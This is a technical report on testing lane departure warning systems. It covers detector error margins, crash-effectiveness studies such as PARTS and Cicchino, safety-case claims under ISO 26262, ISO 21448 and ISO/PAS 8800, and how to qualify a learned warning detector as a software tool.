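How much the choice of method matters depends on the detector. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large random samples, the prediction-powered estimate never has a greater variance than the Rogan-Gladen one. In their tests with language models as judges, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about twice as wide as the prediction-powered ones. But those judges were poor, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46. In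 the example of 1,000 reviewed stretches, the sum is 1.96 and the two methods' margins are 0.79 and 0.75 points, so the choice makes little difference.

Neither method makes very rare events easy to count. If only 10 of 10,000 stretches contain the event, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one. Reviewing every stretch the detector marks, plus a random sample of the rest, is more efficient. But even if people check 1,000 unmarked stretches and find no events, the upper bound on the event rate in the other unmarked stretches is still 0.3%, or nearly 30 missed events.

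### Start times close to the limit

A detector can find every warning and still get their start times wrong. To check its timing, the laboratory subtracts the reference start from the detected start in each run. The average difference is the bias, and the standard deviation of the differences is the spread. For example, the starts that Medghalchi and Vogel list are about 0.03 s early on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 s.

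The laboratory can correct the detector's bias after measuring it for each warning design. With a spread of 0.03 s, 25 runs determine the bias to within about 0.012 s, which is less than 1 cm of drift at 0.7 m/s. The laboratory can't correct the spread, so a person needs to check runs close to the pass limit.

ISO/IEC (2012), in their guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a specification, distinguish the consumer's risk of accepting a bad item from the producer's risk of rejecting a good one. A review band can limit both. Take a limit of 10 cm past the edge and a lateral speed of 0.7 m/s:

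1. The detected starts are 0.03 s early, so the laboratory adds 0.03 × 0.7 = 2.1 cm to each measured position.
2. The spread in timing also comes to 2.1 cm. If the 3 cm allowance for position error represents two standard deviations, one standard deviation is 1.5 cm. Together they make √(2.1² + 1.5²) = 2.6 cm.
3. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a margin of 4.2 cm. With normally distributed errors, a car exactly at the limit then has a 5% chance of passing without review and a 5% chance of failing without review.

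The software passes runs with corrected positions below 5.8 cm and fails those above 14.2 cm. A person decides the runs in between. For example, a person decides a run with an uncorrected position of 4.5 cm, because the correction moves it to 6.6 cm, above the pass limit. At a lateral speed of 0.2 m/s, the margin is only 2.7 cm.

The laboratory can set its maximum risk below 5%. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from UKAS, the UK body that accredits laboratories, includes rules that pass an item only if the probability of false acceptance is below a set maximum. Since passing a late warning is worse than reviewing an extra case, there is a good case for a wider margin on the passing side.

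In a close case, the reviewer needs a second record, such as one from an accelerometer on the steering wheel, because the start of the vibration is hard to see in the torque signal. The reviewer should estimate the start from this record before seeing the detector's output. If the result is still unclear, the laboratory can repeat the run. *Statistical methods*, iTeh Standards' summary of an ISO standard on conformity, describes a two-stage procedure that likewise uses a second assessment to reduce wrong decisions.

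The calculation assumes that large errors are rare. A detector that occasionally mistakes a bump for the start of a warning could place the warning half a second early, which is a position error of 35 cm at 0.7 m/s. No reasonable band would cover an error that large, so the laboratory should report the largest timing errors as well as the standard deviation.

### Checking again after an update

All these figures apply to only one combination of car, sensor and detector. A software update can make the car's warning vibration gentler or shorter, and a new torque sensor can change the background noise. Retraining the detector may improve it on most cars and make it worse on one. A new version of the detector may also need to be requalified as a tool under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles.

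When the detector changes, the laboratory can run the old and new versions on the same stored recordings and examine every difference in their output. Some engineers in Babu and colleagues' study recommended a fixed evaluation set for such purposes, and one blamed leakage on constantly re-splitting the data, which left no valid test set. But a team that repeatedly adjusts its detector to do well on a fixed set will eventually fit the detector to that set, so it needs another set that it uses only for the final check.

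Detecting a change in the car or the sensor requires new runs with known answers, because stored recordings can't show it. If an update raises the false detection rate from 1% to 5%, there is a 95% chance of at least one false detection in 60 runs without a warning. But even at the old rate that chance is 45%, so one false detection doesn't prove that anything changed, and it makes sense to do more runs before blaming the update.

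Between these checks, the laboratory can monitor figures that need no human labels, such as the typical length of detected warnings and the detector's average confidence. If warnings on one car model usually last 0.67 s and the detector starts marking them as 0.9 s long, something has changed, which could be the car, the sensor or the detector. People should review that car model's runs until the laboratory knows the cause.

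## Estimating whether the warning prevents crashes

A car that detects every drift can still leave the road as often as a car without lane departure warning (LDW), because the driver may be asleep, react too late or have switched the warning off. Small trials can't show how often this happens. In *Research on Evaluation Method of Lane Departure Warning System*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2020) compared departures with and without LDW in 32 hours of test driving in China and found only a slight improvement, which was not statistically significant. Crashes are far rarer than departures, so researchers need records from a very large number of vehicles. They also have to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the warning.

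### Cars with the warning against cars without it

The most direct method is to compare crashes per unit of exposure, such as years insured, between cars with and without LDW. Cicchino (2018), in *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates*, did this for single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes in 25 US states from 2009 to 2015. LDW was optional on the cars she studied, so she could compare cars of the same model and year with and without it.

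Cars with LDW had 18% fewer of these crashes than expected. When Cicchino also adjusted for differences between the drivers, the reduction shrank to 11% (p < 0.05). The reduction in crashes with injuries shrank from 24% to 21%, and the adjusted figure was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06).

The fall from 18% to 11% illustrates this method's main bias, which is that people who pay extra for a safety function differ from people who don't. Researchers can adjust for age and sex, but not for how carefully somebody drives. Cicchino's estimate of an 86% reduction in fatal crashes deserves little weight, because there were too few fatal crashes to adjust for differences between drivers.

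Researchers can check for remaining bias by looking for an apparent benefit where the function can't have provided one. Nissan Rogues with partial driving automation crashed less on limited-access roads than Rogues with simpler functions. But they also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or below, where drivers would hardly have used the automation, so something else must explain at least part of the difference.

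Insurance claims can include minor crashes that nobody reports to the police, but the data don't include the type of crash. Suppose one claim in eight comes from a drift out of the lane, and LDW prevents 11% of those. Total claims would then fall by only 1.4%, which other differences between cars could easily hide. *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2017) reports that claims analyses had found no separate benefit from LDW, even on the few vehicles that had it without other crash-avoidance functions. Because the claims data combine all types of crash, this is weak evidence against a modest effect.

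The other difficulty is separating the effect of LDW from the effects of the functions bundled with it. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 that compared six bundles of functions and four stand-alone systems. The study used insurance claims for collision, property damage and bodily injury, according to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026). Claims fell as the bundles grew. But the fuller bundle listed in Roads & Bridges' *Which Driver Assistance Features Are Actually Reducing Crashes?* combines LDW with steering intervention, front and rear automatic braking, adaptive cruise control and automatic high beams, and any of these functions could account for a lower claim rate.

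### Unrelated crashes as a measure of exposure

Researchers often don't know how far each car has travelled. Induced exposure gets round this by using crashes that the function shouldn't affect, usually those in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. The calculation is:

odds ratio = (relevant crashes / control crashes, equipped cars) / (relevant crashes / control crashes, unequipped cars)

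reduction = 1 − odds ratio

*Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes* (Scharber, 2024) gives an example in which equipped cars have 150 road departures and 100 control crashes, and unequipped cars have 2,000 and 1,000. The odds ratio is (150/100) / (2,000/1,000) = 0.75, a 25% reduction.

The uncertainty depends on all four counts. The standard error of the odds ratio's natural logarithm is:

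√(1/150 + 1/100 + 1/2,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.135

The 95% interval for the odds ratio is therefore 0.75 × e^(±1.96 × 0.135), or 0.58 to 0.98, so the reduction could be from 2% to 42%. More than half of the variance comes from the 100 control crashes of equipped cars. Adding thousands more unequipped cars would barely narrow the interval.

The largest dataset comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (PARTS, 2025) links 98 million US vehicles to police reports from 16 states. The unadjusted reductions in the table are calculated by applying the formula directly to the PARTS counts. The adjusted reductions are the published results, which account for the driver, the road, the model year and other factors.

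| Functions fitted | Single-vehicle road departures | Control crashes | Unadjusted reduction | Adjusted reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 133,761 | 586,899 | – | – |
| LDW alone | 20,530 | 98,405 | 8% | 2% (−1 to 5%) |
| LDW and LKA | 31,408 | 202,283 | 32% | 5% (3 to 8%) |
| LDW, LKA and lane centring | 17,819 | 131,119 | 40% | 4% (1 to 8%) |

The adjustment removes 27 percentage points, which is most of the apparent benefit. An adjustment that large could easily be wrong by two or three points, so there is reason to be careful with the benefit that remains. The adjustment is hardest to get right for recent cars, because so few of them lack these functions. For model years 2020 to 2023, PARTS had to assume that the effect of model year continued the trend of 2015 to 2019.

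Induced exposure is biased mainly when the control crashes don't reflect how much the equipped and unequipped cars are driven. In Scharber's data, women drove 52% of the equipped cars in control crashes but only 42% of the unequipped ones. New Zealand research suggests that women are hit from behind more often than men for the distance they drive. If that also holds in the US, the control crashes overstate how far the equipped cars travelled, which makes the function look more effective than it is. Scharber's model adjusts for sex, but no model can adjust for traits missing from the crash reports.

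PARTS has also checked the method against actual mileage. NHTSA's *PARTS*, an overview of the partnership, reports that automatic emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 50% when researchers used mileage and by 48% when they used the established crash-based methods. The two results agree closely for an effect that large, but a difference of two percentage points would be as large as the whole estimate for LDW alone.

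### Warning alone, and warning with steering

The highest estimate comes from a Swedish study of Volvo cars. Sternlund and colleagues (2017) estimated that LDW cut head-on and single-vehicle injury crashes by 53% on dry or wet roads with speed limits of at least 70 km/h. The lower confidence limit was 11%, so the true effect could be much smaller. Scharber left this study and two others out of her main comparison because they had fairly small samples or didn't control for confounding.

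Several of the best-known US results concern LDW combined with LKA. Scharber summarises a University of Michigan study by Leslie and colleagues (2023), who matched General Motors cars from model years 2017 to 2021 to police reports from 14 states. Their largest road departure sample had 15,669 vehicles, 3,599 of them with LKA. Spicer and colleagues (2021) studied Toyotas and measured exposure in days since purchase. Scharber used data on 3,509 vehicles in fatal crashes between 2016 and 2022.

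PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) repeats the partnership's analysis by severity of injury. The table includes its results for crashes with moderate or worse injuries:

| Study | Functions | Crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino | LDW | Single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on | 11% | Excludes zero |
| Sternlund and colleagues | LDW | Head-on and single-vehicle, with injury | 53% | Lower limit 11% |
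| PARTS | LDW alone | Road departure, with injury | 5% | −1 to 9% |
| PARTS | LDW and LKA | Road departure, with injury | 9% | 5 to 13% |
| PARTS | LDW, LKA and lane centring | Road departure, with injury | 11% | 5 to 16% |
| Leslie and colleagues | LDW and LKA | Road departure, above 30 mph (48 km/h) | 15% | Excludes zero |
| Spicer and colleagues | LDW and LKA | Road departure | 9% | 1 to 16% |
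| Scharber | LDW and LKA | Fatal road departure | 24% | 2 to 42% |

PARTS found no statistically significant benefit from LDW alone at any level of injury. There may still be a benefit, since the confidence interval for injury crashes extends to 9%. That interval also overlaps the one for LDW with LKA. Steering intervention probably adds some benefit because it doesn't depend on the driver's reaction, but the PARTS figures don't establish how much.

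Lane centring adds no clear benefit. In Motor1's June 2026 article *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian of the IIHS takes a similar view of lane centring and adaptive cruise control, but the article describes LDW as beneficial.

The most defensible estimate is that LDW alone reduces road departure crashes of US passenger cars by between zero and 10%. Cicchino's estimate of 11% is just above that range and covers more types of crash.

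### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because the researchers count different crashes. Cicchino included head-on crashes, as did Sternlund and colleagues. PARTS left out all two-vehicle crashes because its data don't show which car left its lane first. Wiacek, who compared track tests with crash data, counted an average of 9,615 fatal crashes a year in drift scenarios, of which 2,983 involved drifting towards oncoming traffic.

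Counting crashes that no warning could affect makes LDW look less effective. Ali and colleagues found that loss of control preceded 22% of road departure crashes in their recordings of everyday driving. Scharber excluded such crashes, but the PARTS definition does not explicitly exclude them. If LDW cannot affect 22% of the counted crashes and reduces the rest by 10%, the measured reduction is only 7.8%.

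In the PARTS injury study, all three combinations of functions were notably less effective in fleet vehicles than in privately bought ones. This may be because careful drivers are more likely to buy the functions, which would inflate the private figures, while fleet drivers often don't choose their car's equipment. Fleet drivers may also be unfamiliar with the functions and switch them off. However, IIHS cites a 2015 study in which LDW nearly halved the relevant crashes of trucks in US fleets, so fleet use doesn't rule out a large effect.

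PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examines the conditions in which equipped cars still crash. Among 78,607 road departures, cars with LDW, LKA and lane centring were overrepresented when the driver was 65 or older and on roads with three lanes or at least five. These conditions are good ones to check for weaknesses, but the comparison doesn't measure how many crashes the functions prevent.

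None of the PARTS studies could determine whether the function was on when the car crashed.

### How many drivers switch the warning off

IIHS researchers have measured how many drivers leave LDW on by checking cars that owners brought to dealers for service. In an early study of Hondas, only a third had LDW on, while all but one had forward collision warning on, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*. Later studies covered more manufacturers. Kelley Blue Book (2024) reports that the share of cars with LDW on rose from 51% in 2016 to 87% in 2024.

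In both years, drivers were more likely to switch off systems that beeped than those that used a light or vibration, and more manufacturers had moved away from beeps by 2024. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* suggests that drivers find vibration less annoying than sound. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) attributes the decline in opting out to manufacturers' efforts and growing awareness that the systems can improve safety.

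The newer rates come from *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025), which covers more than 2,000 vehicles from six manufacturers, serviced at dealerships in the Washington, DC, area. It includes only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts. People who take their cars to a dealer may also not be typical of drivers who crash.

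Switching off dilutes the measured effect:

measured reduction = share switched on × reduction when on

If half of the drivers in Cicchino's study had LDW on, the 11% reduction in crashes she measured would correspond to a 22% reduction for those drivers. With 87% of drivers leaving it on, as in 2024, the measured reduction should be about 19%. This assumes that drivers who switch LDW off are otherwise just as likely to crash as those who leave it on.

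The PARTS results don't show such a rise. They include cars up to model year 2023, but the benefit didn't change significantly between older and newer cars. Even if half of the PARTS drivers with LDW alone had switched it off, the upper limit of 5% for all road departures would only double to 10%. Drivers switching the system off can therefore explain some of the difference between studies, but it can't account for the whole gap between the PARTS result and the 53% from Sweden.

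### Crashes that a warning cannot prevent

Simulation adds a warning to a recorded crash, so it avoids the problem of comparing different buyers. Its main bias comes from assumptions about what the system and the driver would have done.

One such simulation used 128 US road departure crashes from 2011 to 2015. The researchers took each car's path from scene diagrams and its speed from the event data recorder, which stores data from the last moments before an impact. The warning came when the leading tyre crossed the line. The simulated driver reacted after either 0.38 or 1.36 s, then steered back as sharply as surface friction allowed. A crash counted as prevented if the car missed the object it had originally hit first.

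LDW prevented 37% of crashes with the fast reaction and 17% with the slow one. Automatic steering with no delay prevented 51%. The crashes that remained had several causes:

- In 33 cases, the researchers assumed that neither system would help. In 23 of these the car had left the road more than once, so the driver already knew about the departure. In the other 10 it had crossed a rumble strip, which had already given a warning.
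- Another 29 crashes happened even with immediate steering. No car avoided a crash if it would have hit the object less than 0.55 s after crossing the line.
- With the slow reaction, the car hit something before the driver responded in almost 40% of simulated crashes. At 90 km/h, a car travels 34 m in 1.36 s.

Automatic steering was less effective at avoiding barriers close to the road than other objects. Guardrails and other traffic barriers made up 16% of the objects hit in the original crashes, but 29% of those still hit with automatic steering.

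The simulation assumes that every driver responds, that the system always detects the lane edge, and that a car that misses one object doesn't hit another, all of which raise the estimated benefit. It also delays the warning until the tyre reaches the line, which lowers the estimate. The four cars tested in 2021 warned 0.76 s earlier than that on average, which would offset more than half of the slow reaction time.

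Many real drivers could not have reacted within either time. IIHS researchers examined 631 lane-drift crashes and found that 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated, a group that includes people who were dozing or ill. A loud or strong warning might wake a dozing driver, but it can't help one who has lost consciousness. Alcohol can also interfere with a driver's response. About 40% of the drivers in the fatal road departures Scharber studied had been drinking, compared with 3% in her control crashes. Because it is uncertain how drivers respond to warnings, NHTSA has planned a study of up to 80 drivers, described in *Examining the Effectiveness of Lane Departure Warning and Lane Keep Assist*.

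### From relevant crashes to crashes prevented

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many fatal crashes LDW could prevent if every US passenger vehicle had it. Scharber counts 4,593 fatal single-vehicle road departures a year, on average from 2018 to 2022, on dry or wet roads with speed limits of at least 40 mph (64 km/h). The calculation multiplies that number by the share that remains at each step:

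| Condition | Share | Fatal crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant crashes | – | 4,593 |
| Warning switched on | 0.87 | 3,996 |
| Markings visible to the system | 0.84 | 3,357 |
| Driver able to respond | 0.66 | 2,215 |
| Enough time to avoid the crash | 0.173 to 0.373 | 383 to 826 |

About 2,200 crashes meet the first three conditions, so a warning could reach a driver able to act on it. After allowing for the time available, the estimate falls to between 380 and 830 prevented crashes, or 8 to 18% of the original number. In an early forecast cited by Barickman and colleagues, Pomerleau estimated that LDW could prevent about 10% of road departure crashes.

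The share for markings, 0.84, is the weakest input because nobody measured it in these crashes. The estimate instead uses the rate at which the factory-fitted system in NHTSA's 2007 road trial warned of deliberate departures. Replacing it with 0.47, the availability of the prototype in the 2006 Michigan trial, cuts the benefit to 5 to 10%. Keeping 0.84 but using the 2016 switch-on rate of 51% gives a benefit of 5 to 11%.

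Each share must also apply to the crashes remaining after the previous step, but the shares come from different groups of drivers and crashes. If people who drink and drive are also more likely to switch the warning off, 87% is too high for the drivers who matter most to the estimate. The shares for response and time may also be too high, because a drunk driver who reacts is likely to react slowly. Such errors could help explain why the calculation gives a larger benefit than PARTS measured for LDW alone.

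Better crash records would reduce the guesswork. PARTS proposes adding telematics (data that cars transmit while in use) to find out whether a function was on and whether it activated before the crash.

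## Building the safety argument and placing the detector in it

Crash statistics take years to accumulate, but a manufacturer must judge whether its lane departure warning is safe before it sells the first car. It can set out its reasons in a safety case, which divides one broad claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. A learned event detector can supply some of that evidence, provided that someone has worked out how its errors would affect the argument.

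### Four claims and their evidence

Consider a car that warns by vibrating the steering wheel. The broad claim is that its LDW is acceptably safe on marked roads at 65 to 130 km/h, for a driver who remains responsible for steering. Four narrower claims support it:

| Claim | Example of a criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It warns in time | In at least 95% of unintended departures, the wheel vibrates before the tyre is 0.3 m past the line's inner edge | Track tests, and road recordings with an independent measure of position |
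| It seldom warns without cause | At most one warning per 100 km when the car isn't drifting | Long drives by ordinary drivers, with a sample of warnings reviewed on video |
| It detects its own faults and shows them | Every fault that engineers introduce on purpose lights a symbol within 5 s, and none makes the wheel shake hard enough to disturb the steering | Fault-injection tests, and a systematic analysis of what could fail |
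| Drivers understand its limits | After a month's use, 90% of drivers know that it doesn't warn on unmarked roads or in town | Interviews with ordinary drivers, and recordings of where they look |

The numbers are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own.

All four claims have to hold for the same sensitivity setting and software version. Earlier warnings support the first claim but weaken the second. If a manufacturer timed the warnings at the most sensitive setting and counted the needless ones at the least sensitive, both results would be true, but no driver could get both at once.

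The stated conditions also link the claims. If the camera can't find lane lines in heavy rain, the manufacturer can improve the camera or exclude heavy rain from the claim about timing. If it excludes heavy rain, the car has to display a symbol when the function is unavailable, and drivers have to notice the symbol and know what it means. Each exclusion makes the timing claim easier to support, but makes it harder to support the claims that the car shows when the function is unavailable and that drivers notice and understand the symbol.

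Recordings of warnings and steering do little to support the claim about drivers. A clear explanation in the owner's manual shows that the manufacturer described the limits, but many owners won't have read it. Even drivers who can list the limits may look away from the road for longer once they have a warning to rely on, so the evidence should include where they look.

### Harm with and without a malfunction

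Three ISO documents each cover part of the work behind these claims. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a loose camera connector or a programming error. It doesn't cover how well a system performs when nothing is wrong with it. The 2018 edition still applies, although a new draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers software tools, went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

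Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain). Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E1 to E4. Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorous the development must be.

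*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that combines the ratings. For events rated at least S1 and C1, the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total gives "QM" (quality management), which means the event needs no ASIL.

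Suppose a fault makes the wheel vibrate so violently that the driver struggles to steer. On a fast road this hazard might be rated S3, E4 and C2, which add up to 9, or ASIL C. An obvious safeguard is a separate limit on the strength of the vibration.

A fault that silences the warning is harder to rate. LDW is meant for drivers who have stopped paying attention, and a driver who is asleep can't control the drift. With S3, C3 and an exposure of only E2, the total is 8, or ASIL B. A manufacturer could argue instead that the driver should be steering anyway, so the event is generally controllable and needs no ASIL. ASIL B better fits the drivers the function is supposed to help, although it treats a broken warning more strictly than a car sold without one.

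The analysis can become large even for a single function. NHTSA applied the first phase of ISO 26262 to automated lane centring and derived 5 safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional safety requirements. A function that only warns should need fewer, because it can't steer the car out of its lane.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, which may result from a poor specification or inadequate performance. For LDW, the causes include a worn line the camera can't see, a needless warning that startles the driver, and over-reliance on the system. The standard includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate abuse. It probably covers a driver who checks a phone for longer because they expect the car to warn them, but probably not one who decides to nap on the motorway.

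It is debatable whether ISO 21448 applies to a function that only warns. Its scope covers functions whose safety depends on awareness of the surroundings derived from complex sensors and algorithms, "especially" emergency intervention and automation levels 1 to 5. A warning belongs to level 0, but the word "especially" does not exclude other functions, and a camera-based LDW meets the general condition. Most of the road trials examined faults in how the system sensed and interpreted its surroundings. ISO has begun work on a second edition.

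Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, summarise the process in ISO 21448. Engineers first identify conditions that could trigger harmful behaviour. They verify that the system copes with the known hazardous scenarios, then look for unknown ones through broader testing and add any they find to the known list. If the remaining risk is too high, they modify the function and repeat the process. For LDW, a known scenario might be a wet road at night, while an unknown one might be a type of kerb that the camera mistakes for a line.

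A QM rating under ISO 26262 doesn't remove the need to assess the remaining risk under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm give the example of a hands-off driving function whose perception software wrongly judges that the road is suitable, so the driver lets go of the wheel when they should be steering. They rate the event S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, and QM overall because the driver remains responsible. By their own table, S2 and C2 give QM only if exposure is E1 or E2. ISO 21448 still requires the assessment because people could be hurt and might not be able to prevent it.

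Abbaspour and colleagues assume, rather than measure, that the remaining risk is too high, so their example illustrates a procedure and provides little evidence about real cars. But the reasoning also applies to LDW. A manufacturer that rates a missed warning as QM still has to find out how often worn or wet lane markings cause one.

The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification (PAS) that covers learned components in the vehicle. It has separate clauses on safety requirements, data, verification, safety analysis and measures during operation, including retraining. If a lane-finding network misses yellow roadworks lines, a manufacturer following ISO 21448 would consider what happens to the driver, while following ISO/PAS 8800 it would examine whether the training data contained enough yellow lines and how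 it would check a retrained network.

ISO has marked the specification for revision. A related project, which appears in DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June 2026 and is meant to produce a technical report.

The EU's AI Act affects type-approved vehicles mainly indirectly. Vehicle type-approval law is on a list of product laws to which the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under type-approval law, so carmakers will meet them through future vehicle regulations.

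### Part of the product, or a tool that tests it

A learned lane-finding model is part of the car, so if it misses a line, the driver may get no warning. An offline event detector affects drivers only indirectly. If it marks a warning that didn't happen, an engineer may wrongly conclude that the car is working, but this affects drivers only if the manufacturer then sells the car with the fault.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the lane-finding model. Its scope excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, although manufacturers can use it as a reference where no more specific guidance exists. It has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, but it does have a clause on tools for developing AI models, which becomes relevant if the detector is also used for that purpose.

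Suppose the manufacturer uses the detector to find drifts that triggered no warning, then trains the car's lane-finding model on video of them. The training data will lack any drifts the detector missed, and the new model may be no better at handling those cases. The detector's errors then affect the product itself, so a manufacturer that reuses a test tool in this way needs to assess it again for the new purpose.

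Monitoring cars already on the road is another borderline case. ISO/PAS 8800 gives field monitoring by elements outside the vehicle as an example of an indirect effect on safety. The document covers how that monitoring interacts with the car, but not how the monitoring software is developed.

### How much confidence the tool needs

Part 8 of ISO 26262 contains a procedure for deciding how much to trust a software tool. Read literally, the procedure applies to tools used for activities that ISO 26262 requires, such as checking that an injected fault lights the right symbol. It does not apply to tools that measure ordinary warning times, because the standard does not cover nominal performance. But a false detection hides a missing warning in the same way in fault tests and warning-time tests, so it makes sense to use the procedure for both.

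Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, sets out the steps, starting with tool impact. A tool is TI1 if it can neither introduce an error into the product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. A detector that determines whether the car gave a warning is TI2, because a false detection can conceal a fault.

Next comes the chance of noticing the tool's error. TD1 means high confidence that something will prevent or detect it, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 means low or unknown confidence. The two classes together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

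- TI1, or TI2 with TD1: TCL1, which needs no qualification
- TI2 with TD2: TCL2, which needs qualification
- TI2 with TD3: TCL3, which needs the most rigorous qualification

Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, whereas Bagnara describes it as low. Siemens means confidence that nothing will go wrong, while Bagnara means how much confidence must be established in the tool itself. A TCL doesn't measure a tool's quality in either sense, and the same detector can be TCL1 in one laboratory and TCL3 in another.

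In the earlier example, a car gives no warning in 100 of 2,000 runs, and a detector with a lenient threshold hides 5 of those failures. Suppose that in 80 of the 100 runs the car never requested a warning, and in the other 20 it sent the request but the vibration motor didn't respond. The false detections come from bumps in the road.

People review only the runs in which the detector finds no warning, so without a cross-check no later step would reveal the hidden failures. The error detection class is then TD3 and the tool confidence level is TCL3.

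A software cross-check compares each marked warning with the requests on the vehicle bus and flags any warning that has no request. On average, this exposes 4 of the 5 hidden failures and adds only 4 reviews. It misses the remaining failure, in which the motor did not run, because the request was on the bus and the bump supplied the vibration. To cover that case, the driver can provoke a warning before and after each session and confirm that the wheel shakes. This would reveal a dead motor, though perhaps not one that fails intermittently.

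| How the laboratory uses the detector | What could expose a false detection | Error detection | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's result is final | Nothing | TD3 | TCL3 |
| People also recheck a random tenth of marked warnings | A one-in-ten chance for each error | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Software compares marked warnings with requests on the bus | A missing request | TD2 | TCL2 |
| The same, with a motor check before and after each session | A missing request or a dead motor | TD1 | TCL1 |

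These classifications are judgements, because the classes have no percentages attached. An assessor might reasonably want evidence that the bus log is complete before accepting TD1.

The choice of bus signal matters because a bump in the road moves the steering wheel. The bump could show up in both the torque and the steering angle, which Medghalchi and Vogel used as their reference, and cause errors in both checks. The warning request, by contrast, doesn't depend on the road surface.

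*ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, by Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, warns about such common causes. Two compilers, for example, may contain the same bought-in component and make the same mistake. A second detector trained on the same images as the first would be a similarly weak check.

Slotosch and colleagues also assess each use of a tool separately and give the tool the highest level found for any use. A warning detector has at least two uses, establishing whether the car warned and when. The bus request can expose a reported warning that never happened. It can also catch some gross timing errors, since a vibration can't start before the car has requested it. It won't reveal a reported start that is 0.05 s too early, because the delay between request and vibration varies. The detector can therefore be TCL1 for finding warnings but TCL3 for timing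 them. The level for timing would be lower if a person timed every run near the limit from a second record.

The assessment should also cover the recording equipment. Medghalchi and Vogel's equipment puts all sensors on a common time base by interpolating missing values and skipping surplus ones. If it kept only 20 values a second without filtering first, a 19 Hz vibration would appear in the recording at 1 Hz, and no detector could distinguish it from a real 1 Hz vibration. Keeping 100 values a second avoids this problem for a vibration this slow.

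This kind of analysis can save work. Slotosch and colleagues applied it to 37 tools with 136 uses in an automotive software project. At first 11 tools needed qualification, but only one did after the team added some checks, most of them as simple as reading a log file. The analysis took two days per tool on average, compared with an assumed ten days or more to qualify one. Their company developed the analysis software, so it has an interest in the comparison, but adding simple checks before qualifying a tool is a sound principle.

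### Qualifying a learned detector

A laboratory that can't use bus data has to review every run or qualify the detector. ISO provides four methods, and Bagnara gives their ratings for TCL3 tools at ASIL C and D:

| Method | Rating at ASIL C and D | Value for a learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Recommended | Low, because nobody notices hidden errors in use |
| Evaluation of the development process | Recommended | Some, because it can reveal leakage between training and test data |
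| Validation of the tool | Highly recommended | High, because it measures the errors directly |
| Development to a safety standard | Highly recommended | Uncertain, because ISO/PAS 8800 wasn't written for such tools |

A laboratory could use a bad detector for years without a complaint, because a false detection produces a result that looks like any other pass. Years of trouble-free use are therefore weaker evidence for a detector than for a compiler, since people notice when a program crashes.

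Siemens also prefers validation, arguing that people don't always follow their written process. Siemens sells qualified tools, but its argument is even stronger for learned software, because a team can follow every step correctly and still end up with a network that fails on one design of steering wheel.

Conventional tools can be validated with fairly little testing. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) qualifies a verification tool by testing it on a subset of all cases, which it considers sufficient. That is reasonable if the tool follows explicit rules, because a few cases can exercise each rule. A learned detector has no such rules to test, so the laboratory has to estimate its error rates from many runs, including runs without a warning and runs with cars that were not in the training data.

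Bagnara stresses that validation must be done in the user's own environment, with the exact configuration used in production. For a detector, the configuration includes the network's weights, the image filter, the confidence threshold, the torque sensor and the sampling rate. If a laboratory lowers the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 after validation, it is using an unvalidated tool. The plan should also state what the detector will be used for, the highest ASIL involved and what people will do when the detector fails.

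The user remains responsible even if a supplier provides test material. Bagnara, whose company sells code-checking software, dismisses claims about "certified tools" as marketing. Siemens also rejects certificates that cover all future versions. Any retraining of a learned detector creates a new version, even if the code is unchanged.

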